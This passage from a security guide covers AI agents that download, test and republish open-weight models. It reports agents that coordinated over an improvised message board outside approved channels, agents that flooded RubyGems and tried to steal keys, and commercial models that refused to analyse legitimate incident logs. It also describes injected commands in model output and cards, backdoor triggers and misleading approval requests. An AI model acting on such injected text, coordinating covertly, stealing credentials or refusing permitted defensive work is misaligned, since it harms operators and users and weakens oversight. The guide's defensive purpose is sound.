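Other tasks, such as writing summaries, are harder to protect because someone has to read the output, and an agent costs the least to use. The agent's prompt would then contain text from a model by an unknown maker. After Mir2k changed the templates, for example, the models began every answer with a Windows command. A testing agent with command-line access might treat such a line as a useful suggestion or a step needed to complete the test, though no public experiment has measured how often this happens. The agent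 that reads the summaries should therefore have no tools either.

Developers train models to give tool results less authority than the operator's and the user's instructions, and a managed model's output reaches the agent as a tool result. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board to coordinate before the July intrusion. OpenAI plans to extend this training with new environments that teach its models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside approved channels. The output of a model under test is also an unapproved channel for instructions, but it isn't clear whether the new training will cover it or how well it will work.

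A good score is evidence of the model's quality but not of its safety, since the 500 complaints may not include a backdoor's trigger.

### Publishing the result

When the agent uploads the compressed model, people who download it have to trust the agent as it trusted its own sources. The agent can also repeat a mistake much faster than a human volunteer. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites researchers who say that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software, with 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys. OpenAI says the tasks were benign.

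Processing a model doesn't guarantee that it is free of tampering. An agent that republishes a fine-tuned model passes on any altered vocabulary entry, as Divyanshu warns. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that pruning, compression and fine-tuning can reduce some kinds of poisoning and hidden malware. But pruning or compression could also activate a backdoor designed to appear at that step, so an agent should repeat its safety tests on the file it intends to publish.

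An agent that has not been able to verify a file should not pass it on. It should take the template and tokenizer from the original developer, and choose the files to upload from a list instead of uploading its whole working folder, which may contain logs, keys or an unneeded pickle file. It should also publish a record that others can check:

- the source repository and its exact revision;
- the program and settings that produced the new file;
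- a checksum for every published file;
- any change to the template or tokenizer, with the reason;
- the tests the agent ran on this version, and known gaps in them.

The last item matters because a card stating that nobody has checked for backdoors is more useful than a copied claim that the model is safe. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't copy the original developer's benchmark scores without stating which version of the model was tested.

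Publication is also difficult to reverse. Hugging Face can disable a repository within a day, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded or uploaded elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable for an agent to ask for a person's approval every time it publishes, even if the earlier steps ran without interruption.

### When to ask a person

The joint guide says that system designers or operators, not agents, should decide which actions need approval. This is sensible because text that persuades an agent that a command is harmless will probably also persuade it that nobody needs to check the command. The guide also recommends that agents by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. An operator can write most of the stopping rules in advance, and a program outside the agent can enforce many of them.

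| Step | Stop and ask when |
|---|---|
| Choose a model | The account is not on the operator's approved list |
| Read the card | The card asks the user to run a command, log in or change a security setting |
| Download | The files differ from the approved revision, or are far too small for the model described |
| Load | The model needs custom code or an unrestricted pickle loader |
| Render the template | The template differs from the reviewed copy |
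| Run the model | The process tries to reach the network or files outside its own folder |
| Read the output | The next step would run something the model wrote outside the isolated machine |
| Publish | Every time |

Government advice differs on how often people should intervene. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person approve an agent's high-impact or sensitive actions. In August, it went further and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly when the agent deals with outside services (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

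Following the stricter advice would take a lot of time on this job. If the agent runs 200 shell commands and a person spends one minute on each, the approvals take more than three hours. There seems to be no published measurement of how much of a burden approvals are, but ML Intern's unattended mode suggests that many users would rather not be asked. People who answer hundreds of similar requests will probably stop reading them, which would make the approvals useless as protection.

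An agent can run ordinary commands without approval on a disposable machine that has no secrets or network connection, since the worst it can do is ruin that machine. A person still approves each command that would run anywhere else and every request for a password or a connection. In the complaints job, this would reduce the approvals from 200 to perhaps five. The arrangement is only as safe as the isolation, so it is better suited to an organisation that can set up its machines properly than to someone running an agent on a personal laptop.

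An agent's confident, polished explanations can lead even careful people to approve harmful actions, a problem Sotiropoulos and colleagues include among OWASP's ten risks. An approval request should therefore show the exact command, the file it came from and what the command can access before any explanation from the agent, because an agent misled by a malicious model card will repeat the card's reasons without recognizing the deception.

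Some operators have a second agent check the first one's plans, which the joint guide recommends as an additional layer. This can catch ordinary mistakes, but if both agents read the same model card or model output, the same text can mislead both, particularly if they run the same language model. An agent that runs on an open-weight model may also have a poisoned template or poisoned weights of its own, as in the agent experiments by Fogel and colleagues. Cautious instructions don't reliably protect against this, so something outside the agent has to limit its permissions.

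Strict rules also exclude some legitimate models. PyTorch's restricted loader rejects some popular ones, and a company that refused all custom code would have to wait to use some of the newest. For most models, though, the supply-chain guidance is right that safe formats and restricted loading rarely have significant disadvantages.

A person can instead read the code once for each version and add that exact revision to the company's registry. The agent can then load it repeatedly without asking. According to New Business, Britain's NCSC expects agents to be most useful for repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks. Converting each new release from a familiar developer fits that description, but trying an unknown uploader's model that comes with its own code does not.

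A registry also helps when there is no time for a review. While investigating the July intrusion, Hugging Face found that commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safety filters couldn't distinguish its staff from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. It now advises other organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.
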